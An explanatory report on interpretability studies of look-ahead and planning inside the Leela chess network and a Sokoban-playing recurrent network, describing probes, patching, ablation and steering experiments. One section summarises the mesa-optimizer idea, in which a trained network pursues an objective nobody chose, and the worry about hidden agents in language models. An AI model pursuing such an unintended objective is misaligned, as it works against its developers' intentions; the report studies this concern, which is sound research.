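# Look-ahead inside chess and Sokoban networks, and what it suggests about planning in language models

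## What are the chess and Sokoban networks, and what would count as planning inside them?

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built around a neural network. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Nobody programmed a planning method into either network, so any method it has came from training. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have examined the internals of both networks to find out whether they use *look-ahead*, meaning that they represent future moves internally and use those representations to choose the present move. The games suit this kind of work because their rules are exact, good play is easy to check, and decades of planning programs for such games give researchers some idea of what to look for.

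We can't tell from a network's moves alone whether it looked ahead. A network that outputs a good move may have worked out what would follow, or it may have recognised a kind of position in which such moves tend to be good. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks often win material, and a network could learn to play them from the geometry alone, without representing the capture that comes next. Harder positions make recognition less plausible but don't rule it out, since a large network can store a great many patterns. Nor does a bad move prove that look-ahead was missing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports positions in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but the final output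 is a different one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, calls this distance between what models do and what anyone understands of how they do it the "interpretability gap".

### The chess network

Leela normally combines its neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional program that explores many continuations with the network as its guide. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied only the policy network, which maps a position to a probability for each possible move. This network processes each position in a single pass from input to output, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass.

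The policy network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between them. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square can draw information from every other square, whereas a token in a language model that writes text can draw only on the tokens before it. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about as many as the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, the units that carry information between squares. Every square has its own list of 768 numbers, which each layer updates, so a researcher can examine what the network stores at a particular square and layer, such as h4 in layer 10.

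The network scores each move using only the final numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the *target square*. A separate output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. An automated player on the website Lichess reached ratings above 2600 using only a Leela policy network slightly smaller than the one in these experiments. That is below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

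The network's developers trained it to reproduce the results of tree searches run by an earlier version of Leela. In a single pass, it had to match conclusions that the search had reached by examining continuations one after another. Its strength could come from look-ahead it developed to do this, from patterns it learned from the enormous number of solved positions in its training data, or from both.

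In this report, a *move* is a single turn by one player, which chess players call a ply. The 1st move belongs to the player whose turn it is, the 2nd is the opponent's reply, and the 3rd is the first player's next move. A position's *principal variation* is the best line of play for both sides from there. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use throughout their paper, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The knight's move looks like a blunder if you consider only the first two moves, because White loses the knight.

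### Sokoban and the DRC

Sokoban has one player and no opponent. The agent walks up, down, left or right on a grid with walls, and by walking into a box it pushes the box one square ahead. It can push only one box at a time, and if a wall or a second box stands in the way, nothing moves. It can never pull. The levels in these studies have a playable area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four target squares to cover, and the agent has roughly 120 steps. (A target in Sokoban is a marked goal for a box; in chess a target square is wherever a moved piece lands.)

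Because the agent cannot pull boxes, some mistakes cannot be undone. A box in a corner is stuck, since the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a target at the mouth of a corridor, a box right beside it, and another box and target at the corridor's far end. Pushing the near box onto its target looks like progress and earns an immediate reward, but it seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

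*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the DRC. The network is recurrent, so it carries a hidden state from each step of the game to the next. It is also convolutional, meaning it performs the same small computation at every square, using that square and its immediate neighbours. The hidden state is therefore laid out like the board. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and each of these 32 "channels", viewed across all squares, forms a map of the level. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which stacks three layers and runs the stack three times before each action, giving nine layers of computation in sequence. It has 1.29 million parameters, while Leela has more than eighty times as many.

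The DRC learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It played hundreds of thousands of levels, earning one point for putting a box on a target and ten for finishing a level, with a penalty for taking a box off a target and a small penalty for every step. Its designers gave it no simulator of Sokoban and no search procedure, but they could give it extra *thinking steps*, in which the network computes on an unchanged board without acting. Because the hidden state carries over, each step can build on what the last one computed. Leela's policy network has no thinking steps and processes each position from scratch.

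Two groups have since trained and examined their own copies of DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues gave theirs a symbolic description of each square, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, gave theirs a small image of the board. Any finding they share therefore comes from two separately trained networks.

### Three definitions

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected an agent that plans to generalise easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. They tested the DRC on all three. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. Extra thinking steps raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not show this improvement.

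Guez and colleagues argued for leaving the mechanism out of the definition. If someone trains a network to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, they ask, should a definition of planning exclude it merely because it contains no explicit simulation of the future? This case is close to Leela's actual history. But near-perfect imitation on familiar positions doesn't show which mechanism the network uses, and the mechanism matters for predicting how the network will act in situations that nobody has tested. The behavioural tests also fit some networks badly. Researchers can't give Leela's policy network more time on a position, because it does a fixed amount of computation on each one. Bush and colleagues also object that behaviour resembling planning may come from other mechanisms that happen to produce it in the environments where researchers looked.

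Bush and colleagues define planning by what happens inside an agent. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of potential future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires an explicit model of the world for the agent to consult, but theirs allows any way of predicting consequences. It stays close to the older idea in artificial intelligence of planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal. Evaluation is the hardest condition to check. As evidence of it, they look for plans that improve or change course after meeting an obstacle, but a plan could change course even if nothing in the network evaluates its consequences.

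Taufeeque and colleagues separate what Bush and colleagues join. For them, too, a plan is a sequence of future actions. Taken alone this is a very weak notion, since every agent will go on to do something, and the weight falls on a second definition, that of a *causally represented* plan. Let *z* be the network's internal state now, *s* a later state of the game, and *a* the action that the agent will take there. The network causally represents its plan if two things hold:

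- **Prediction:** some simple model *m* can read the later action off the present internal state, so that *a* ≈ *m*(*z*, *s*) with sufficient accuracy.
- **Causality:** when researchers alter *z*, the agent's later actions change in the way that *m* predicts.

Search consists of generating several plans, which may be partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A network that laid down a single route and followed it would have a causally represented plan but would not be searching. It would meet Bush and colleagues' definition only if some part of it had assessed the route. Jenner and colleagues make a similar distinction for chess. They claim that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but leave open whether it compares several. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether these networks "really plan" comes from treating look-ahead, causally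 represented plans and search as the same thing.

### Reading and altering a network

Apart from the behavioural tests, all of this requires access to a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers mainly use four tools.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes that take the 32 numbers one layer holds at one square of the Sokoban board and predict the direction in which a box will next leave that square, with "never" as a fifth answer. Each answer *k* has a learned vector *w*<sub>k</sub>, and its score is the dot product *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g*, where *g* is the activations. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Such a probe has only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes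 on the raw board, and these did far worse. For chess, Jenner and colleagues instead trained a control probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

These controls guard against a probe that computes a feature itself instead of reading it from the network. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. Simple probes do not remove the problem, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in those networks' activations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was practically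 the same for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary text. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with.

The same could easily happen in chess. If a network tracks which squares a rook attacks, even for reasons unrelated to future moves, that information would help a probe a lot in guessing where the rook will land two turns from now. A probe finds a correlation between activations and moves, so testing whether the network depends on the information requires intervening on the activations.

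*Activation patching* does so by substituting activations from one run into another. For the puzzle in which the knight goes to g6 and the rook later goes to h4, researchers make a second, "corrupted" board that differs in one detail, chosen so that the knight move is no longer good. They run the network on both boards. They then rerun it on the original board, but replace the activation at one square in one layer, such as h4 in layer 10, with the corresponding activation from the corrupted board. If the network now gives the knight move a lower probability, the original activation at h4 held information that the choice depended on, even though no piece goes to h4 until the 3rd move.

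Researchers measure the effect as a *log-odds reduction*. If the network gives the correct move probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the reduction is how much this falls. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to about 18%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, points out that patching can miss effects spread over many components. Cruz also notes that probes in Leela pick up information about the opponent's replies, but patching doesn't show conclusively that the network uses it.

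*Ablation* removes a component by setting it to zero. Each attention head in Leela has a 64 by 64 table of weights that determine how much each square draws on each other square. In the example, one can zero the single weight through which g6 draws on h4, leave the other 4,095 alone, and see whether the network still finds the knight move. But a zero may be a value that never occurred there in training, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the information removed. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in the DRC by erasing only what a channel had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute the rest from the current board. This would remove a stored plan while otherwise keeping the activations close to normal.

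In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations, rather than deleting something from them, and check for a particular change in behaviour. Bush and colleagues used the vectors from their own probes. To make the network represent answer *k* at some square, they replaced *g* with *g* + *w*<sub>k</sub>. In a level with a short path and a long one, they added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the agent then takes the long path, which it would otherwise avoid, the representation that the probe reads guides the agent. Researchers have to scale the added vector carefully, because one that is too small changes nothing and one that is too large takes the activations out of their normal range.

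Steering also reveals when a probe predicts well but editing the network with it has little effect. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict which way the agent itself would move. The probe was fairly accurate, scoring 72 out of 100 on a standard measure, but when they edited the network along the probe's direction, the agent's action changed as intended in only about 7% of cases.

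### Plans over text and plans over outcomes

In both games the network outputs moves that change the board, so a plan for its next few outputs is also a plan for what will happen. A language model outputs text one token at a time, and it may choose the current token for the sake of later ones, as a poet picks the words of a line so that it can end on a rhyme. This *text-directed planning* can occur without *world-directed planning*, which is choosing tokens for the effects the text will have outside itself.

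The difference matters to people who ask whether a system trained only to predict could come to contain an agent with goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the usual terms for discussing this question. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching rather than the cap itself. A *mesa-optimizer* is a network that training has made into an optimizer. Its objective is whatever worked in training, which may differ from what the developers intended. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then put into a maze with blue doors, it may go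 skilfully to other red objects instead.

A language model that planned only its text could still be an optimizer of sentences. The worry about hidden agents concerns a model that selects text for its effects, in pursuit of an objective that nobody chose. Look-ahead and a causally represented plan both fall well short of that, because the definition of an optimizer requires search guided by an explicit objective. Even that definition may not be the right test. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to make a system's objectives coherent, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that coherence.

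## Does the chess network use future moves to choose the present one?

On many hard tactical puzzles, the chess network does use future moves to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues concluded this after overwriting what the network stores at the square where its own next piece will land, cutting connections that carry information out of that square, and training a probe to read the next move from the activations. Their claim is limited to a single line of play in positions they selected because look-ahead seemed likely there.

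### One puzzle

The knight puzzle from the previous section is enough to explain all of the experiments. White has a rook on d4, a knight on f4 and a queen whose diagonal runs to g8. Black's king is on h8, with a pawn in front of it on h7. The knight moves to g6 with check, and the pawn has to take it. Now that the pawn has left the h-file, nothing shields the king there. The knight has also left the fourth rank, so the rook can move from d4 to h4. This is checkmate, because the rook attacks the king along the open file and the queen covers g8.

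The rook cannot currently reach h4 because the knight is in the way. The square is empty, and its importance isn't obvious without thinking two moves ahead. If the network's choice of the knight move depends on what it has stored at h4, we need to explain why.

### Selecting the puzzles

Even strong human players settle many positions by general principles, and a search for look-ahead in such positions might find nothing. Jenner and colleagues therefore began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, whose software extracts them from human games. Each has one winning move and a solution at least three moves long. The researchers then brought in a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

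- The weak network gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in the solution, so every one of them is hard to find.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious and there is only one 3rd move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles survived, or 2.5% of the original set. When Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria, they got 23,601.

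The second condition is there for a practical reason. When Leela solves a puzzle, researchers know which continuation to look for in its activations. When it fails, it may have looked ahead along any of a great many wrong lines. (Sandmann and colleagues have since run the same tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, which a later section takes up.)

The comparison with the weak network affected the results more. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues say that their first experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because many of the puzzles could be solved by pattern matching. When they removed every puzzle the weak network could solve, the results became "instantly cleaner". According to the paper, they set the exact thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the experimental results. But they decided to filter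 this way after disappointing early results. This is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the effect sizes describe the positions where the mechanism shows up best.

### Changing one detail of the board

Activation patching needs a second board for every puzzle, and the choice of that board determines what the experiment can detect. If the two boards are very different, most of the network's activations will differ too, and swapping almost any of them will change the output. When Jenner and colleagues patched from a randomly chosen puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important at once. They got more useful results by making one small change to the original board by hand that altered the best move for a non-obvious reason. They then used the weak network to automate making such changes.

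For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred candidate boards, each of which adds one pawn, removes one pawn, or moves one other piece to an empty square. The program keeps a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move drops below 10% and the weak network's log-odds for that move fall by at most 0.2, which would take a probability of 50% to about 45%. It also rejects boards that make the player's position clearly better, since the old move's probability might fall there only because a stronger move has appeared. From the remaining boards, it picks the one that least changes the weak network's probabilities across all moves.

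In the example, the corrupted board differs from the original at h6. This square lies between h4 and the king on h8, so any piece there blocks the rook's check, and White has given up a knight for nothing. The square matters to a player who has thought ahead to the rook move, but not to one who sees only the knight, the pawn and the king.

The method singles out whatever lets Leela outperform the weak network. Look-ahead would give Leela that advantage, but a larger stock of memorised patterns might too, and selecting boards this way cannot distinguish between the two.

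Leela normally takes in the last eight positions of the game as well as the current one, so a program that alters one board would also have to invent a plausible history for it. To avoid this, the researchers trained the network a little further so that it no longer relied on the history. The adjusted version solves the puzzles as well as the original and is competitive with it in games.

### The information on h4

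Leela scores a move using only the squares where it starts and ends, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves at the squares involved. If so, the information stored at h4 should affect the network's decision to move the knight to g6.

They tested it by patching one square in one layer at a time. In the example, patching affects the decision most at h6 in an early layer and at g6 in a late one. The two boards differ at h6, and the network reads the knight move's score from g6, so the researchers expected both results from how the network is built. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, which is empty on both boards, so the network starts with identical numbers there in the two runs. If replacing the numbers at h4 in a middle layer changes the decision, information about h6 must have reached h4 by then, and the decision must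 depend on it.

The same pattern holds on average across all the puzzles. Patching the target square of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88, which takes a probability of 50% to about 13%. For comparison, the researchers left out the three squares already discussed and took the most damaging of the remaining 61 in each puzzle. Patching these lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, which takes 50% to about 37%. This comparison favors the other squares, because it uses the largest effect among 61 of them in each puzzle. The 3rd-move square is therefore unlikely to matter only because it lies in a busy part of the board, since patching other squares in the same area would then often have as large an effect.

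The effect varies between puzzles, so a typical puzzle does not necessarily lose the average of 1.88. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they appear, often cutting a move's probability from 50 or 60% to around 10%. But some puzzles show no effect, even after filtering. The team looked at a number of these and found a reason in each case, though Jenner granted that this might not convince readers.

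Jenner and colleagues also repeated the interventions while measuring the output of the value head, which estimates the network's chances of winning. The results were much the same. Patching the 3rd-move square lowers this estimate as well as the network's preference for the winning move. This shows that the effect is not a quirk of how the network scores moves, because the value head takes in numbers from all 64 squares. The two results are not independent evidence, though, since both outputs draw on the same 15 layers.

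### From h4 back to g6

Information the network stores at h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches f4 or g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn to find the ones that carry it there. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

Each of the 4,096 attention weights in L12H12 sets how much one square draws on another. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight is the one that sets how much the 1st move's target square draws on the 3rd move's target square, which in the example means how much g6 draws on h4. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

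In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one weight alone to zero reduced the correct move's log-odds by over 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the head together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, and very few of them can matter this much individually.

Still, in most puzzles the loss from cutting this connection is smaller than 1.5, so the network must either have other ways of moving the information or not need it there. Cruz later sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land and found that L12H12 matters most in puzzles like the knight example, where the opponent captures the first piece and the player's next move lands on a different square, especially if that move gives checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. When all three land on the same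 square, as in a series of captures, two heads in layer 11 seem to matter more.

For the same puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move the network would rank highest if it stopped after each layer. From layer 4 to layer 8, the top move is rook to c4, which attacks the black queen. The knight move takes the lead after layer 9 with a probability of only 15%, which rises to 16% after layer 10, 35% after layer 11, 53% after layer 12 and 71% at the end. This roughly fits the other results, in which h4 is important around layers 10 and 11 and g6 replaces it after layer 12. But the knight move's probability had already more than doubled in layer 11, before L12H12 could contribute anything, so this head cannot be the only cause of the increase.

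### What a rook on h4 would do

Knowing that a rook can go to h4 is of little use unless the network also knows what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues looked for a part of the network that works this out, and found candidates they call *piece-movement heads*. In a "knight head", each square draws mainly on the squares a knight's move away, and bishop and rook heads work similarly. By inspecting attention tables for randomly chosen positions, the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They left out kings and pawns, which were harder to study, and suspect that the network handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

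A network could have heads like these without looking ahead. Any chess player has to know which pieces attack which squares right now, and Leela's input lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The hypothesis was that the network also uses these heads for pieces that have not yet moved to a square. If so, rook heads would carry information from h4 to other squares about the effects of a rook on h4, before any rook is there.

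To test this, the researchers cut the connections leading out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that makes the 3rd move. In the example, they would zero the weights through which other squares draw on h4 in all 29 rook heads. They kept the connection to the square the piece comes from, which here is d4. The network could then still represent the rook's move from d4 to h4, but would have trouble registering that a rook on h4 gives checkmate.

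The knight puzzle illustrates the method but is too short for the experiment, which used only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves so that there were still consequences to work out after the third move. In 60% of these longer puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5.

This affects far more puzzles than cutting the single connection in L12H12, but for a rook move it removes about 1,800 weights instead of one, and some of them may have served simpler purposes. Jenner and colleagues therefore ran two controls, cutting connections in the heads for other types of piece and cutting connections from a randomly chosen square. Neither had much effect. The random square is a fairly weak control, since most squares on a chessboard have no part in a given tactic. The other control is better because it cuts the same kind of connection and changes only which piece's movements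 the network loses. Its result suggests that the network depends on what this piece could do from its future square.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The interventions show that the 3rd-move square is important, but not that the network's activations identify the 3rd move. To test that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe with the same mathematical form as the head L12H12. They reasoned that if the head can find h4 starting from g6, such a probe should be able to learn to do so too.

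Let *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> be the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and let *h*<sub>y</sub> be the list of 768 numbers that the network holds at square *y* after a given layer. Jenner and colleagues define the probe's prediction as

Pr(*t*<sub>3</sub> = *y* | *t*<sub>1</sub>) = softmax<sub>y</sub>( *h*<sub>y</sub><sup>T</sup> *U*<sup>T</sup> *V* *h*<sub>t1</sub> + *c* )

Here *U* and *V* are learned 32 × 768 matrices, and *c* is a learned bias. In the example, *V* condenses the 768 numbers at g6 into 32, and *U* does the same for each candidate square. The probe then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for that candidate. Softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probe is called bilinear because each score is linear in the numbers from g6 and also in those from the candidate square. Apart from the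 bias, L12H12 uses the same kind of product to compute how much g6 should draw on h4. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, starts from *t*<sub>3</sub> and predicts which square the piece comes from.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the 3rd move's target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. Sandmann and colleagues got 90% when they repeated the experiment. High accuracy was possible because the probe receives the 1st move and the selected puzzles each have one clear 3rd move. It would not be possible in positions where the opponent has several good replies.

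This probe has about 49,000 parameters, far more than the 160 in each probe that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban network, so it could compute more of the answer itself. However, the same kind of probe reached only 15% accuracy on the copy of Leela with random parameters. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even a random network passes on some useful information about the position. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from what Leela learned in training.

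The comparison with the random copy does not rule out that the probe could be guessing the move from how the trained network represents attacked squares. Jenner told Filan that the probing result would be suggestive on its own but hard to interpret. The interventions show what the network depends on, but connecting them with future moves takes some argument. The two kinds of evidence are complementary, and both point to the same square.

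No single experiment has yet connected what the probe reads to how the network chooses its move. When the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, the network often played worse, but random changes of a similar size did about as much harm. They also have not shown that adding a direction from the probe makes the network prepare a different future move. The chess experiments show that disturbing the stored information spoils the present move, but not that someone could write a different plan into the network, which Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires.

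### Where the evidence is thin

Most of these results don't show the network using the opponent's move. In puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, patching the 2nd-move square has little effect, and Cruz found no class of puzzle in which it has a significant direct effect. One would expect that square to matter about as much as the 3rd-move square. A player calculating the knight sacrifice, for instance, has to consider the pawn capture, because the rook has no mate until the pawn leaves the h-file. That example can't be used to check the 2nd move's effect, though, because the pawn captures on g6, where the knight has just landed.

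Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, so there may be little to work out. Also, removing the opponent's best reply from the network's calculations would not make the first move look worse. For example, if the network missed that the pawn can take the knight, it would have no reason to avoid g6. The second explanation is a good one, and it means that this kind of patching is poorly suited to detecting whether the network considers the opponent's moves. The network may well represent them, as Cruz's probes suggest, and Jenner and colleagues noticed an attention head that seems to draw on the opponent's likely moves, though they did not study it systematically. The causal evidence so far covers the player's own next move, but not the full sequence of move, reply and next move.

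Jenner and colleagues say they don't know why the network seems to store so little about a future move at the square the piece comes from. Cruz compared puzzles with different arrangements of starting squares and also found no significant direct role for those squares.

The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% in the original Lichess collection. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Sacrifices are probably hard for the weak network, so the filter selects for them. The effects are generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles than in the other 17%, although most results follow the same overall pattern in both groups. L12H12 is the exception. When the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the connection between the 1st-move and 3rd-move squares does less damage than zeroing the head's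 other 4,095 weights, so the head may have a different function there. The effects may be stronger in same-square puzzles because sacrifices require more look-ahead, or because the researchers found components that specialise in sacrifices and missed those that handle other tactics.

Nobody has measured how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. In the comments on their post, Jenner and colleagues say that, anecdotally, the look-ahead mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states", and that much of Leela's strength comes from sound decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. The network probably combines look-ahead with simpler rules, but the experiments don't show how.

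The experiments also leave open what the algorithm is. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might start with an attractive future move, such as mate on h4, and look for a present move that makes it possible. Or it might start with candidates for the present move, such as the knight to g6, and judge each by its best follow-up. Either would make h4 important and give L12H12 information to carry back to g6. The experiments follow one line of play in each puzzle and barely test how far ahead the network looks, though Cruz has since examined longer and alternative lines. On a more sceptical reading, the network has only learned to recognise the whole three-move combination, including the condition that h4 must be available to the rook, and calculates nothing.

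## Does the chess network calculate, or recognise patterns several moves long?

Nobody has settled this yet. Jenner and colleagues got the results one would expect from a network that calculates as a chess player does, working through a line of moves and judging the position at the end. A user of the online forum LessWrong, p.b., objected that stored patterns could produce the same results, and then tested Leela on composed chess problems. Cruz has since found effects of moves further ahead and of a second line of play. These findings make simple memorisation less likely but don't exclude it.

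### How a stored pattern could pass for calculation

p.b. explains the objection with the knight puzzle, in a discussion with Jenner titled *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* Early in training, a network might learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would sometimes sacrifice the knight when the combination doesn't work, and with more examples it would learn the exceptions. A black bishop on d2, for instance, could drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 would guard h4. In the end the network would have a detailed pattern, and one of its conditions would be that the rook can safely land on h4.

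Overwriting what this network stores at h4 would spoil the knight move, just as it does in Leela. Any network that reliably solves such puzzles must use information about whether h4 is available, so finding that information doesn't show how the network arrived at it. For this reason, p.b. thinks that methods like patching cannot distinguish calculation from pattern recognition, even in principle.

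The accounts differ in what they predict for unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training position had shown a piece blocking the rook's mate. A network that calculates could still find the bishop's block by working through the moves to a position where the king is no longer in check. A network with stored patterns might detect that a bishop on d2 can reach h6 and still sacrifice the knight, because nothing in training had linked that fact to this combination.

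Jenner doubts that there is a clear line between calculating and recognising patterns. A network might learn about the block only for a rook on h4, or for a rook anywhere on the h-file, or for every rook mate. It could also apply the same knowledge to mates by a bishop, or to a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. A program that runs a simple tree search is at the far end of this range, and its success depends only on how deep and how branching a problem is. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, since attention heads like L12H12 seem to do the same job in a wide range of positions. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which networks do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method.

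p.b. answers that the objection doesn't need a clear line. It needs only some networks that plainly recognise patterns and would still give the same experimental results. That seems right, and it is enough to leave the question open. But if a "pattern" may be as general as one likes, the pattern account becomes very hard to refute, so the useful question is how far Leela's tactical knowledge carries over to positions unlike those it was trained on.

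### A test on composed problems

p.b. tried to answer this using Leela's value head, which estimates the chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, the value head should report that White is almost certain to win. If Leela chooses the move because it resembles moves that tend to work, the estimate could stay moderate or even low.

The problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers try to make their problems hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games, so stored patterns should help less. p.b. collected 193,704 problems, of which 54,424 used the normal rules and had solutions that the chess engine Stockfish confirmed. In many of these White is winning anyway and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. p.b.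 therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves. (A "mate in two" counts only the winner's moves, so the knight puzzle is a mate in two even though it takes three moves as this report counts them.)

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, far more often than it would have by guessing. But its estimates of the chance of winning averaged only about 40% for the mates it solved, compared with about 30% for those it missed. The 40% average stayed the same however long the mate was, whereas a person calculating a mate in eight has many more chances to overlook something than one calculating a mate in four. Leela also solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones. Its estimates followed material, the total value of each side's pieces. When White was far enough behind in material,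 the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot explain a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, while granting that the results also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. The result on material is the most telling. Someone who has found a forced mate has no reason to care about being a rook down.

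The results on depth are weaker evidence. As p.b. points out, the composer of a short mate has few moves in which to be clever and so probably makes the first one more surprising. Length and difficulty therefore don't go together in these problems the way they do in puzzles from ordinary games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) tested a newer Leela network, BT4, without search on mates from Lichess. The network solved 99.6% of the mates in one, 89% of the mates in three and 70.7% of the mates in five. Part of this decline may come from the scoring, if the network had to find every move and not just the first. Calculation and pattern recognition would both produce a decline anyway, because longer combinations take more calculation but are also rarer in training and have more conditions to learn.

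One of Lin and colleagues' examples is harder to reconcile with calculation. White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the network's internal representation of that pawn had almost the same effect. A player who looked one move ahead would see the mate with or without the pawn. The network rarely fails at this depth, but here its choice depended on general features of the position that have no bearing on the mate.

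### Jenner's reply

Jenner suggests that p.b. got these results because the problems may be too hard for Leela. The network may often pick the right first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without having found the reason it wins. In that case, a 40% chance of winning is a sensible estimate. Jenner and colleagues had used a much weaker network to filter their own puzzles for this reason.

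The reply leads to testable predictions. On p.b.'s problems, Jenner expects the weaker network to give the correct moves a fair amount of probability. He expects Leela to be less confident than on the filtered Lichess puzzles and to often go wrong later in the solution. He also expects patching and ablation to have smaller effects. p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected critics to say that this would select the problems that such networks are bad at.

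If Jenner is right, p.b.'s test shows that Leela seldom calculates its way through difficult compositions, which leaves open what it does in easier positions. Another weakness of the comparison between solved and missed problems is that Leela may have partly solved some of the "missed" ones. As the next section describes, it sometimes finds the winning move in its middle layers and then plays something else.

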